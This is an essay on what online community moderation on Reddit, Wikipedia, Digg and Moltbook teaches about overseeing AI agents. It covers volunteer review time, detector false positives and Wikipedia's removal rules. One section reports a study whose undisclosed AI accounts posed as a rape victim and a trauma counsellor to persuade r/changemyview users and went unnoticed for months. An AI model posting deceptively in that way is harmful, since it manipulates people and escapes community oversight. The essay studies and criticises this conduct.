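# Lessons from Online Community Moderation for Overseeing AI Agents in Public Spaces

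## How online communities are moderated and where AI agents enter

An online community is a group of people who contribute posts, comments or edits to a shared place on the internet. Reddit, which hosts many thousands of discussion forums, and Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that its readers write, are two of the largest. Both need moderation, which includes removing spam, settling disputes and blocking people who set out to cause damage. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work on both sites. AI agents now post in online communities too. An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it act on its own over many steps, such as opening an account and then posting. Some communities have also begun to let language models make some moderation decisions.

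The legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, defined moderation as the "governance mechanisms that structure participation in a community" to prevent abuse and help members cooperate. This definition includes the design of a site and the habits of its members as well as the deletion of posts. A member may own the servers, moderate, write or read, and often does several of these at once. For example, someone who comments "NO SPOILERS!" is both adding content and moderating.

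Grimmelmann's example of a community without enough moderation is the "wikitorial" of the *Los Angeles Times*. In June 2005 the newspaper put an editorial on the Iraq War online and invited any reader to rewrite it. Readers fought over which side it should take, vandals posted pornography, and the paper took the page down in less than 48 hours. Wikipedia had made the same open invitation for years and survived. Without enough moderation, too many posts can overload the servers or bury what readers came for. Some posts, such as harassment, have harmful content. Members with a cause can also skew what everyone else sees, for instance by endlessly undoing each other's edits.

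### Four techniques

Grimmelmann sorted what moderators do about such trouble into four techniques: excluding, pricing, organising and norm-setting.

Excluding keeps unwanted members out of a community. Early Facebook, for example, admitted only people with a university email address. A ban excludes an account or person that has already joined (Wikipedia calls the technical measure a block).

Pricing increases the money or effort required to take part. Some forums have charged a one-time $5 fee for an account, which is a small amount for anyone who plans to stay but enough to deter many casual troublemakers.

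Organising changes what reaches readers. It includes deleting, editing, labelling, ranking and filtering. On Slashdot, a technology news site, members rate one another's comments, and readers can choose to see only the highly rated ones.

Norm-setting is the attempt to get members to share expectations about how to behave. When a moderator deletes a picture and leaves a note saying it contained nudity, the author and everyone else who reads the note learn the rule. Grimmelmann considered norm-setting the most important technique and also the hardest, because nobody can create a norm by decree, and stating one sometimes provokes the behaviour it forbids. The other techniques also teach norms, whether or not the moderator intends it. A list of noteworthy posts shows newcomers what a good post looks like, and banning a popular member can make other members lose trust in the moderator, even if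 the ban was fair.

People or software can apply any of the four techniques. Software takes more work to set up than a human moderator but then handles millions of cases with little extra effort. It works best on hard facts, such as how many messages an account has sent, and it can fail everywhere at once. Grimmelmann rated it weakest at norm-setting because it doesn't grasp human subtleties. He was writing in 2015 about filters and scripts, but a language model can read a post in context and write the author an explanation.

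### Who holds power on Reddit and Wikipedia

Both sites have layers of authority. On Reddit, the company is at the top. It owns the servers, writes sitewide rules and can ban any account or close any forum. Each forum, or subreddit, has its own volunteer moderators, who write local rules, remove posts and ban accounts from that subreddit, though not from the rest of Reddit. Moderators use simple bots, mainly AutoModerator, which acts on posts matching patterns they have set. Ordinary members vote posts up or down and report the ones they think break a rule.

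The non-profit that owns Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and sets the terms of use but leaves nearly all decisions about articles and conduct to volunteers. Experienced editors can become administrators if the other editors approve, and administrators can delete pages, lock them against editing and block accounts. Bots that undo vandalism and do other routine work need the community's approval before they run. Any editor can reverse almost any other editor's change, so a good deal of moderation never involves an administrator.

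Volunteer moderators have limited power in both places. As Grimmelmann noted, whoever owns the infrastructure controls the software's rules, and members cannot appeal the owner's decisions. The owner therefore decides who can moderate and how. For example, a subreddit's moderators can forbid AI agents, but they cannot redesign Reddit's sign-up page.

### From self-rule to company moderation

Community rule is the older arrangement. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups that two graduate students created in 1979, readers filtered out posters they disliked and voted on whether to open new groups. LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world that a researcher built in 1990. In early 1993 its programmers announced that they would stop settling disputes. Its members then built a system of petitions and mediation, and by 1996 they had approved 44 petitions. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023)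 tell this history in *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*. They also describe dial-up bulletin boards, where a single operator held all the power but had to listen to users because unhappy ones could dial another board.

These places were fragile. *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (Seering, 2020) recounts the end of CommuniTree, a bulletin board that opened near San Francisco in 1978. Its founders opposed censorship, so they wrote the software to prevent operators from screening messages and to make deletion difficult. This worked while the users were academics and hobbyists. After Apple began supplying computers to schools in 1982, teenagers found the board and filled its disk with obscenities, and it was defunct within a few months.

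Automated posting appeared on Usenet early. A poster using the name Serdar Argic ran a program that answered any mention of Turkey or Armenia with long denials of the Armenian genocide. It posted about 100 messages a day, including replies to people discussing Thanksgiving turkey. Administrators could technically have cancelled all of his messages, but Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci report that a strong norm against cancelling other people's posts deterred them. One administrator eventually offered a cancellation service that users could choose to join.

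As the web spread, the number of internet users worldwide grew from about 2.6 million in 1990 to 413 million in 2000. Tripod, an early host of free home pages that Zuckerman helped to found, had an "abuse" team within its customer service department remove pages, and other young companies did much the same. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci give four reasons for this shift to moderation by companies. Users arrived too fast for anyone to consult them about rules, investors wanted to see that a small staff could cope, lawyers worried about liability, and new users no longer shared a common background. The account is partly Zuckerman's own recollection, and it leaves open whether these reasons fully explain the change. The result is that on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, the company makes the rules and its staff or contractors enforce them.

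Reddit and Wikipedia kept much of the older model. Robert Peck, a Reddit moderator quoted by Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, wrote that nobody could pay him to moderate all of Reddit. He moderates his own communities unpaid, under rules he helped write.

### The parts of an AI agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open an account or remember earlier sessions. To turn it into an agent, someone has to add software, standing instructions, a memory and accounts. The software passes text to the model, carries out the actions its output calls for, and feeds back the results. The standing instructions, which the software gives the model in every session, describe who the agent is supposed to be and what it should do. The memory, usually a set of text files, carries information from one session to the next. The accounts, with their passwords or keys, let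 the agent post.

OpenClaw is the agent software behind much of the recent research. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a free, open-source personal assistant. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server, receives instructions through messaging apps, and sends the text to a language model of the user's choice. Two months after its release, its code page had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks), according to *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026).

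Most of an OpenClaw agent's standing instructions are in files that anyone can read. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists five: AGENTS.md for operating rules; SOUL.md for persona, tone and limits; USER.md for facts about the user; HEARTBEAT.md for a short checklist used in periodic check-ins; and MEMORY.md for long-term memory. These files influence what the model writes but do not give the agent new abilities. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that the ability to act comes from tools, which the software can execute, and skills, which are written descriptions of how to combine tools for a task.

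An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it running and can change or stop it. The operator picks the model, writes the files, sets the schedule, grants the tools and supplies the accounts. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested how much these choices matter by running thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default settings, and each of the others differed from it in the persona file, the model or the operating rules. The persona file made the largest difference. With the same model, an agent whose persona told it to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one with an explainer persona averaged 261. When only the model changed, the average ranged from 92 to 216 words. Each setting was tested on only one agent, so chance may explain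 some of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the range from 9 to 261.

Operators only partly control their agents. The company that trained the model has already determined much of its behaviour. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own configuration files, so an agent's persona may change after its operator writes it. Wilson and colleagues withheld permission to edit SOUL.md for this reason.

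### Moltbook

The thirteen agents posted on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. People may read it, but its rules reserve posting and voting for agents. It has topic forums called submolts and a reputation score called karma. Meta bought it in March 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moderation began early there too. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, compared two copies of the site taken a week apart in February and found that the platform had deleted 57,093 posts in between. Most were spam, chiefly from operations that used posts to create cryptocurrency tokens.

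In Moltbook's first days, its agents appeared to found a religion and declare humanity obsolete, and newspapers around the world covered it. People were behind much of this. A leaked database showed that some 17,000 human accounts ran the site's 1.5 million registered agents, about 88 each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many accounts people were prompting directly. OpenClaw checks Moltbook on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person telling it to post makes them less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, taken as a sign of human influence. Of six phenomena that had gone viral, none began with a clearly autonomous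 agent.

The 54.8% figure is rough. *Autoreflection* (2026) argues that an agent may post off schedule because another account mentioned it, a failed request had to run again, or someone closed a laptop. Irregular posting therefore doesn't show that a human wrote the posts, although perfectly regular posting around the clock does show automation. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes most Moltbook agents as running on schedules, with people giving occasional guidance to some. Li's own check used a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent needed a new login key. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. But a person had to restore each key, so the check shows that these accounts had attentive operators, but not whether those operators dictated the posts.

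Timing also doesn't reveal instructions that an operator gave in advance. An agent that posts at regular intervals may be following a persona and posting rules that its operator wrote weeks before. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes for this reason that Moltbook's agents are "not fully autonomous", and that spam or manipulation from an agent may be what its operator configured.

### Member and moderator

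AI agents can enter moderated communities as members or as moderators. A member agent posts, comments or edits, and human moderators have to decide whether to admit it, how to correct it and when to remove it. An AI moderator is a system built on a language model that judges posts against a community's rules and may act on its judgement, so its decisions affect people. A community can have both at once.

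Nearly all the evidence on what moderation achieves comes from human communities. When a fee, a warning or a ban worked, it relied on some trait of the people subject to it, and often nobody needed to identify that trait. Applying any of these findings to AI agents requires identifying the trait and checking whether the agent or its operator has it.

The $5 fee stops a casual troublemaker because one person usually wants one account and has little at stake. An operator with 88 agents, the Moltbook average, would owe $440, which might discourage a prankster but would matter little to a firm with something to sell. The note under a deleted picture depends on the author reading it, remembering it and wanting to stay. An agent's software can show the model the note today, but next week's session will include it only if it was saved to memory. The operator, who could permanently change the agent's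 standing instructions, may never see the note.

Peck enforces rules he helped write, in communities he regards as his own. If members put up with his removals because he is one of them, that reason doesn't extend to an AI moderator, though it may still apply to the volunteers who set it up.

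## Volunteer time and the cost of reviewing AI posts

A community's moderation capacity is the amount of review its moderators can do in a day. It depends on how many moderators there are, how long each works and how long a post takes to judge. A subreddit can have a clear and popular rule against AI-written posts and still leave most of them up because nobody has time to read them. The rules do affect capacity, since the same moderators can review more posts when they can apply a rule at a glance.

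### How much time Reddit's moderators give

Reddit's moderators do much of their work out of public view. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates how long this work takes, using moderation logs from 126 subreddits. These logs, which are normally private, list each action a moderator takes and when. Of the 126 subreddits, 84 already published their logs through a bot. The researchers also invited 400 subreddits picked at random, of which 36 agreed, and moderators there brought in six more. The logs covered 142 days on average and held over 800,000 actions by more than 900 human moderators.

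Moderation logs record when an action ended but not when it began, so Li and colleagues estimated how long each action took from the time since the same moderator's previous action. If that gap was longer than 60 seconds, they assumed the moderator had been away and used that moderator's median time for the same kind of action instead. By this measure, moderators worked a median of 10 seconds a day and a mean of 68 seconds. The busiest tenth did 68% of the work, each spending 3 to 40 minutes a day.

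To extend the sample to the whole site, the researchers counted moderators as active if they had recently posted at least one comment marked as coming from a moderator. Reddit had 21,522 active moderators, and the sample had 378. A regression on the 378 predicted each person's time from public data, such as how many marked comments they left and how busy their subreddit was. The researchers applied it to all 21,522 and estimated 466 hours of moderation a day in 2020. As a check, they reweighted the sample to look more like the full population, which gave a range of 359 to 611 hours.

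They then priced the hours at $20 an hour, the median rate that 31 US-based content moderators asked for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. That came to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. At the $6 median for moderators in the Philippines, the same work is worth $1.0 million, and at the US mean of $26 it is worth $4.4 million. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, cites the $3.4 million figure as a minimum.

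The 466-hour figure is a minimum because the logs leave out a lot of work, including answering members' messages, debating hard cases with other moderators and writing bots. The method also counts at most 60 seconds per action, even if a moderator spends ten minutes finding out that an AI-written answer's citations don't exist before clicking "remove". The figure therefore mostly measures quick decisions, and it dates from before ChatGPT.

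### What moderators said about AI posts

In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen volunteer moderators of subreddits that restrict AI content (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2023). They recruited mainly from the largest subreddits, where such rules were most common. Of the top 1% by subscribers, 20% had one, compared with 4% of all the subreddits they checked. Together the moderators oversaw more than 100 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/news and r/WritingPrompts. All came from communities that had already objected to AI content, so the interviews can show what the burdens are but not how common they are across Reddit. The posts the moderators described included text that people had pasted from a chatbot and posts by automated accounts.

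The most direct complaint, about reading time, came from a moderator of r/AskHistorians, where members expect long answers with sources. The moderator said that AI text takes seconds to post but is "a lot slower for people to assess" because someone has to read it to the end. Some of it included fake citations, which made it look well researched.

Acting cautiously takes moderators more time. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive didn't want to ban someone who hadn't used AI, so they sometimes watched a suspected account for a while before acting. Moderators of r/changemyview tried to talk to the author first. Six of the fifteen moderators pasted suspicious posts by hand into detection tools, even though moderators knew these tools make mistakes. Seven relied partly on members to report AI posts. This saves reading, but members also accuse each other wrongly, and moderators then have to deal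 with the argument.

Five moderators of the largest subreddits described attacks on a whole community. On r/AskHistorians, automated accounts using ChatGPT posted so much that the volunteer moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to stop them. A moderator of r/news described a campaign whose accounts built up karma through automated comments, then used it to push a story.

Only three of the fifteen moderators said outright that AI content had increased their workload, and a moderator of r/CryptoCurrency thought the problem had eased since early 2023. That subreddit first allowed AI text if posters disclosed it, but many didn't and quality fell, so its members voted for a ban. Seven moderators reported seeing less AI content after their communities adopted rules against it. Lloyd and colleagues point out that nobody has verified this, and moderators can only count what they notice. The r/explainlikeimfive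 moderator expected a rule to stop some ordinary members but not bots.

### When a community falls behind

Suppose that one AI agent posts 200 items a day in a community and that each takes a moderator two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 6 hours 40 minutes of volunteer time a day, worth $133 at $20 an hour. Seventy such agents would take up about 467 hours a day, as much moderation time as Li and colleagues estimated for all of Reddit in 2020.

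The time moderators need is the number of posts, multiplied by the share they review and the minutes per review. A community falls behind when this exceeds the time its moderators have. For example, a subreddit with ten moderators who each work half an hour a day has 300 minutes of moderator time a day. If posts from human members take up 200 of those minutes, 100 are left for posts from agents. Most of the moderators in Li and colleagues' sample worked far less than half an hour a day.

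| Agents | Posts per agent | Share reviewed | Time per review | Time needed per day | With 100 minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | All | 2 minutes | 6 h 40 min | 5 h short |
| 1 | 200 | All | 30 seconds | 1 h 40 min | Keeps up |
| 1 | 200 | A quarter | 2 minutes | 1 h 40 min | Keeps up |
| 1 | 200 | All | 10 minutes | 33 h 20 min | 31 h 40 min short |
| 5 | 200 | A quarter | 2 minutes | 8 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min short |

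In the first row, moderators review 50 of the agent's posts a day and miss 150, or 1,050 over a week. To keep up, they would have to double their number to twenty, read faster, or read less. Reading less may be acceptable in some places. The r/news moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that most of the team don't mind if a bad post stays up for a few hours and worry more about accounts that come to look legitimate. The fourth row is closer to the situation at r/AskHistorians, where judging a post can mean checking its sources.

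A heavy workload can also reduce the time available for review. According to *The Gray Area*, many volunteer moderators burn out or leave, and because a small share of them do most of the work, a community can lose much of its review time when one or two go.

All of these figures are based on moderators judging every post separately. If they recognise the agent after five posts and ban it, they have spent ten minutes, and removing the rest takes little more. An account that posts 200 times a day is also easy to notice. But if an operator spreads the same 200 posts over 200 accounts, moderators have 200 separate cases to judge, because banning one account deals with only one post.

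### Digg

Digg is a site where members post links and vote them up or down. It once rivalled Reddit, but a 2010 redesign drove many of its users there. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. They opened a new version in public beta on 14 January 2026, and according to TechSpot the company shut it down on 14 March.

The chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots. The first spam arrived within hours. In a memo that Slashdot quoted in *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), he wrote that spammers had noticed almost at once that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". Google ranks a page higher when sites it trusts link to it, so a link on Digg helped spammers even if no member clicked it.

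Digg had paid staff and money to spend on the problem. Chowdhry reported in *Digg* (2026) that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors. Automated accounts kept coming, and they voted as well as posted. A fake vote has no text to review and looks like a real one, so moderators can detect the fraud only from patterns across many accounts. Because votes decide what Digg's readers see first, the company concluded that people could no longer trust the site.

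Digg may also have failed because too few people wanted what it offered. On the day of the layoffs, it said on X, in a post quoted by the Daily Dot, that nothing had been wrong with the staff's performance: "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet." Slashdot's summary also mentions a struggle to attract users. Both problems may have contributed, and each makes the other worse. A new site with few real members has few people to report spam or outvote it, and real visitors who find mostly spam are unlikely to stay. Separating the two would require knowing how many real people joined and whether they left before or after the spam took over. Even so, the case shows that tens of thousands of bans were not enough to save a site in this position.

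Digg cut its team and began rethinking its plans. Fast Company reported that Rose would return full-time in April. By December 2026, the site was back online and carrying news about AI.

### How Wikipedia cut the cost of review

Wikipedia's editors had more work to do on each item, because an encyclopedia article has to be right and stays up for years. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, an advice page by Wikipedia volunteers who find and repair AI-written text, describes the work. The reviewer first searches the article's history for the edit that added the text and checks that it dates from 2023 or later. The reviewer then removes any citation to a source that doesn't exist, along with whatever it was supposed to support, and compares the article with the sources that do exist. Finally, the reviewer rewrites the article, cuts it to a stub or proposes deleting it.

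Wiki Education is a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors. In its review of 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it reported that its staff spent far longer cleaning up AI-written articles from its courses than the writers had probably spent producing them.

Deletion was slow too. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days and have to reach a consensus, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One volunteer who reviews new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

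In August 2025 the editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete some AI-written pages without this discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes one editor, who said that quickly generated bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, another page by the clean-up volunteers, the rule, known as criterion G15, covers a page when only a language model could plausibly have written it and it is reasonable to assume that no person properly reviewed it.

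A few kinds of evidence can meet both conditions. One is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", which any author who read the page would have removed. Others are citations to works that don't exist or are on an unrelated subject. 404 Media reports that the policy's example is a computer science page that cites a paper about a beetle. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that stylistic signs, such as too many dashes or words like "breathtaking", are not enough on their own.

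The rule saves time because a reviewer who finds one unmistakable sign doesn't have to check the remaining citations. But it only catches careless work. If an author or agent removes the chatbot's remarks and cites real papers on the right subject, the page can still be full of errors, and deleting it still requires the week-long discussion. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the clean-up project, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" for this reason.

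It also did nothing about AI text inside existing articles. By March 2026, when Wikipedia's editors voted to prohibit most AI-written article text, they "were being overwhelmed" by reports about it, as one of them told 404 Media for *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (2026). A further rule from 2026 deals with this backlog. Under Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they can undo a whole series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. The guideline sets these conditions:

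- The person has a block for AI use, or is inactive (no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days), or admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a public noticeboard that the removal is appropriate.
- If a block is in force, it is not under appeal or discussion, and the person has had time to appeal, usually about a week.
- The edits match, in timing and pattern, other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

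Whoever removes the text should link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to restore anything worth keeping. If the person who added the text was the article's only significant author, an editor can mark the whole article for deletion. If nobody removes the mark within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the article.

Any editor can reverse a removal, but must first check all of the restored text against its sources, fix what is wrong and take responsibility for the result. The rule shifted this work from whoever suspected a problem to whoever wants to keep the text.

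### Good edits lost

Checking a sample can save editors a lot of time. Suppose someone has made 300 suspect edits and each takes ten minutes to check. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If editors instead check 20 closely, find a clear pattern and undo the other 280 at 15 seconds each, the job takes four and a half hours.

Some of those 280 edits may have been sound. If one in ten was, Wikipedia loses 28 good edits by removing them all unread. Finding those 28 would mean reading all 280, which would take about 100 minutes for each good edit recovered. Few volunteers would think that worthwhile. If half of the edits were sound, recovering each good one would take only 20 minutes, and removing them all unread would be hard to defend. The case for presumptive removal therefore depends on what share of the edits is bad.

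The guideline gives no estimate of this. Wiki Education's experience suggests that the share can be high, since most of the cited sentences its staff checked in AI-written articles were not supported by their sources. Those articles came from newcomers on its courses, though, and an experienced editor who used AI to polish text may have left far fewer errors. Editors can also restore removed text and ask an administrator to bring back a deleted article, but someone has to notice the removal first, which is less likely on a subject with few readers.

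Mistakes also harm the people accused. In their guide, the clean-up volunteers warn that even people who use language models heavily misjudge about one article in ten. In a forum thread titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing described being falsely accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The editor called the search for a remedy "bruising". Wikipedia's arbitration committee had dismissed a formal complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation had rejected another without giving a reason. This is one side of an unfinished dispute, and it concerns an accusation, not a presumptive removal. But Wikipedia depends on experienced volunteers to review articles, so if one leaves, it loses reviewing capacity as well as an author.

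The waiting period for appeals protects people blocked on Wikipedia. It protects inactive editors less, because they may not see the removal in time to object. The guideline classes an abandoned AI agent's account as inactive, along with the account of a person who has taken a month off.

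## Knowing whether an account is an AI agent

Moderators who suspect that a post is "AI" may be asking whether AI wrote the text, whether an agent runs the account, or whether the account breaks a rule. Any one of these can be true without the other two, but people often treat them as one question.

Whether AI wrote a post, whether an agent runs the account, and whether the post breaks the rules are separate questions. Someone who pastes a chatbot's salsa recipe into a post has posted AI text, but no agent runs the account. The post may also be within the rules. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) quotes a subreddit rule that accepts AI recipes if the poster makes the salsa and adds a real photo of it. An agent can also post text that no AI wrote, such as a cook's own recipes that she has it publish on a schedule. r/MealPrepSunday bans bots unless they provide "exceptional value",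 so it might allow this one. A person who types insults by hand breaks the rules of most communities without using AI.

A post's wording is evidence of who wrote it, while steady posting around the clock is evidence of who runs the account. Whether either matters depends on the community's rule. Lloyd and colleagues left r/MealPrepSunday's rule on bots out of their count of AI rules because a bot need not use AI. Of the 4,458 rules they counted, only about 3% mentioned bots. Most covered images, text or other content, regardless of who or what posted it.

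### Disclosure and detection

Moderators can learn whether an account is an AI agent through disclosure or detection. Disclosure is an open statement that an AI agent runs the account, made on its profile or in reply to a question. TomWikiAssist, an agent that edited Wikipedia, disclosed this when asked. Detection means inferring the answer from evidence such as wording, timing or links between accounts, whether or not the operator cooperates.

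A disclosure that an account is an AI agent takes seconds to read and is usually true, since few people on Reddit gain anything by posing as one. Moltbook is an exception, because its agents-only rule gives people a reason to pose as agents. The absence of a disclosure proves very little, since people and concealed agents both lack one. For accounts without a disclosure, moderators have to rely on detection.

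Detectors miss some AI posts and wrongly flag some human ones (false positives). The rarer AI posts are, the larger the share of flagged posts that are false positives. Suppose a community receives 10,000 posts and AI wrote 5% of them, roughly the share that Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, gives for Reddit and Wikipedia. If a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human posts, it flags 450 of the 500 AI posts and 475 of the 9,500 human ones. It classifies nearly 95% of all posts correctly, yet more than half of the posts it flags are by people.

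The table shows how this changes with the share of AI posts and the rate of false positives. The detector catches 90% of AI posts in every row.

| Share of posts by AI | Human posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 40% | 5% | 3,600 | 300 | 92% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |

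The third row uses the highest share that Gilbert gives for LinkedIn. If nine in ten of a detector's flags were right on LinkedIn, most of its flags would be wrong on Reddit. Its flags also become less reliable as moderators drive out AI posts, because the community moves from the second row towards the first.

The 90% and 5% are illustrative. A community can estimate its own false positive rate by running a detector on posts from before ChatGPT's release, since people wrote nearly all of them. Human judges make the same kinds of errors. A reader who misjudged one in ten AI posts and one in ten human posts, about the error rate that Wikipedia's clean-up volunteers warn of, would correctly flag 450 of the 10,000 posts as AI-written and wrongly flag 950.

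A detector can still save work when half its flags are wrong. At two minutes per post, reviewing 925 flagged posts takes about 31 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 posts takes about 333. The harm comes when moderators act on a flag without reviewing the post.

Looking at several posts from each account should also help. Suppose agents run 500 of 10,000 accounts, each account has made three posts, and moderators act only when the detector flags all three. If the errors are independent, the detector catches about 365 of the 500 agents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 73%) and wrongly flags only one or two of the 9,500 people. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the detector will repeatedly flag someone who normally writes like a chatbot. Checking more of that person's posts will only make moderators more confident in the mistake.

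### False accusations on r/AskHistorians

Gilbert, who studies online communities and moderates r/AskHistorians, reports that members there increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it. The subreddit does get AI-powered bots, but members rarely accuse those. They often accuse human experts, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. Readers may now associate the long, formal answers that careful experts write there with chatbots.

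According to Gilbert, the accusations often fall on learners of English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. Some of them withdraw from the community. We would expect this pattern if the false positives come from judgements of style, since a person's way of writing stays the same from one post to the next. Gilbert reports first-hand as a moderator but gives no counts, so the report can't show how often accusations are wrong or how quickly they are rising.

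The moderators remove all public accusations, which protects the accused from a pile-on but leaves the moderators to decide who is human. Gilbert writes that they too have made mistakes, banning real people they took for bots and wrongly telling others that they had used AI. Their policy permits some uses of AI and lets members appeal. An appeal can restore an account, but Gilbert has seen how upsetting false flags are and that some people leave because of them.

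Appeals are also difficult to judge. A member accused of using a chatbot can't prove they wrote a paragraph themselves in the way that someone accused of inventing a source can point to it. Moderators on r/AskHistorians can ask follow-up questions about the subject that an expert should be able to answer, but a good language model can often answer them too.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

The subreddit r/changemyview has almost four million members, who post opinions for others to argue against. A poster whose view changes awards a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. The subreddit's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content and bots. On 26 April 2025, its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months to test how persuasive the comments were.

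The researchers' own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software picked out new posts that the models could answer without knowing about recent events, and assigned each at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, language models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model had guessed them from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
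- In the community-aligned condition, a model trained on past comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

The models drafted 16 replies to each post. Another model chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each chosen reply for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped the posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The gap between personalised and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that profiling the authors helped.

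These figures are not a clean comparison with people, because each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human baseline includes hasty replies. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, but this counts every comment, not just replies to posts that stayed up. Some readers may also have been persuaded by false claims of personal experience rather than by the arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the moderators as saying that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

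The experiment was also an unplanned test of detection. The draft reports that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, but the accounts carried on for months. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and lost 21 to shadow bans within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the subreddit, but nobody else sees its posts. The remaining 13 accounts were enough to run the study. The report gives no reason for the bans. Reddit said it didn't know about the experiment while it was running, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, so the accounts may have looked like spam. If so, a system that wasn't checking for AI stopped more of the accounts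 than readers did.

The moderators' first objection was that nobody had asked them. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand, and that these researchers had manipulated members, while others had only observed them. OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, which involved no unwitting subjects. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' statement that members "deserve a space free from this type of intrusion". Gilbert argued that the study had damaged the subreddit, because members who suspect they are arguing with bots have less reason to take part.

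The researchers admitted breaking the rule and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that people behave differently when they know about an attempt to persuade them. Their university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow all of the platform's rules. Ho reports that this advice was not binding.

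After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The accounts the moderators listed were suspended. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the ethics committee planned stricter reviews, including coordination with communities before such studies. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

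### What subreddits require

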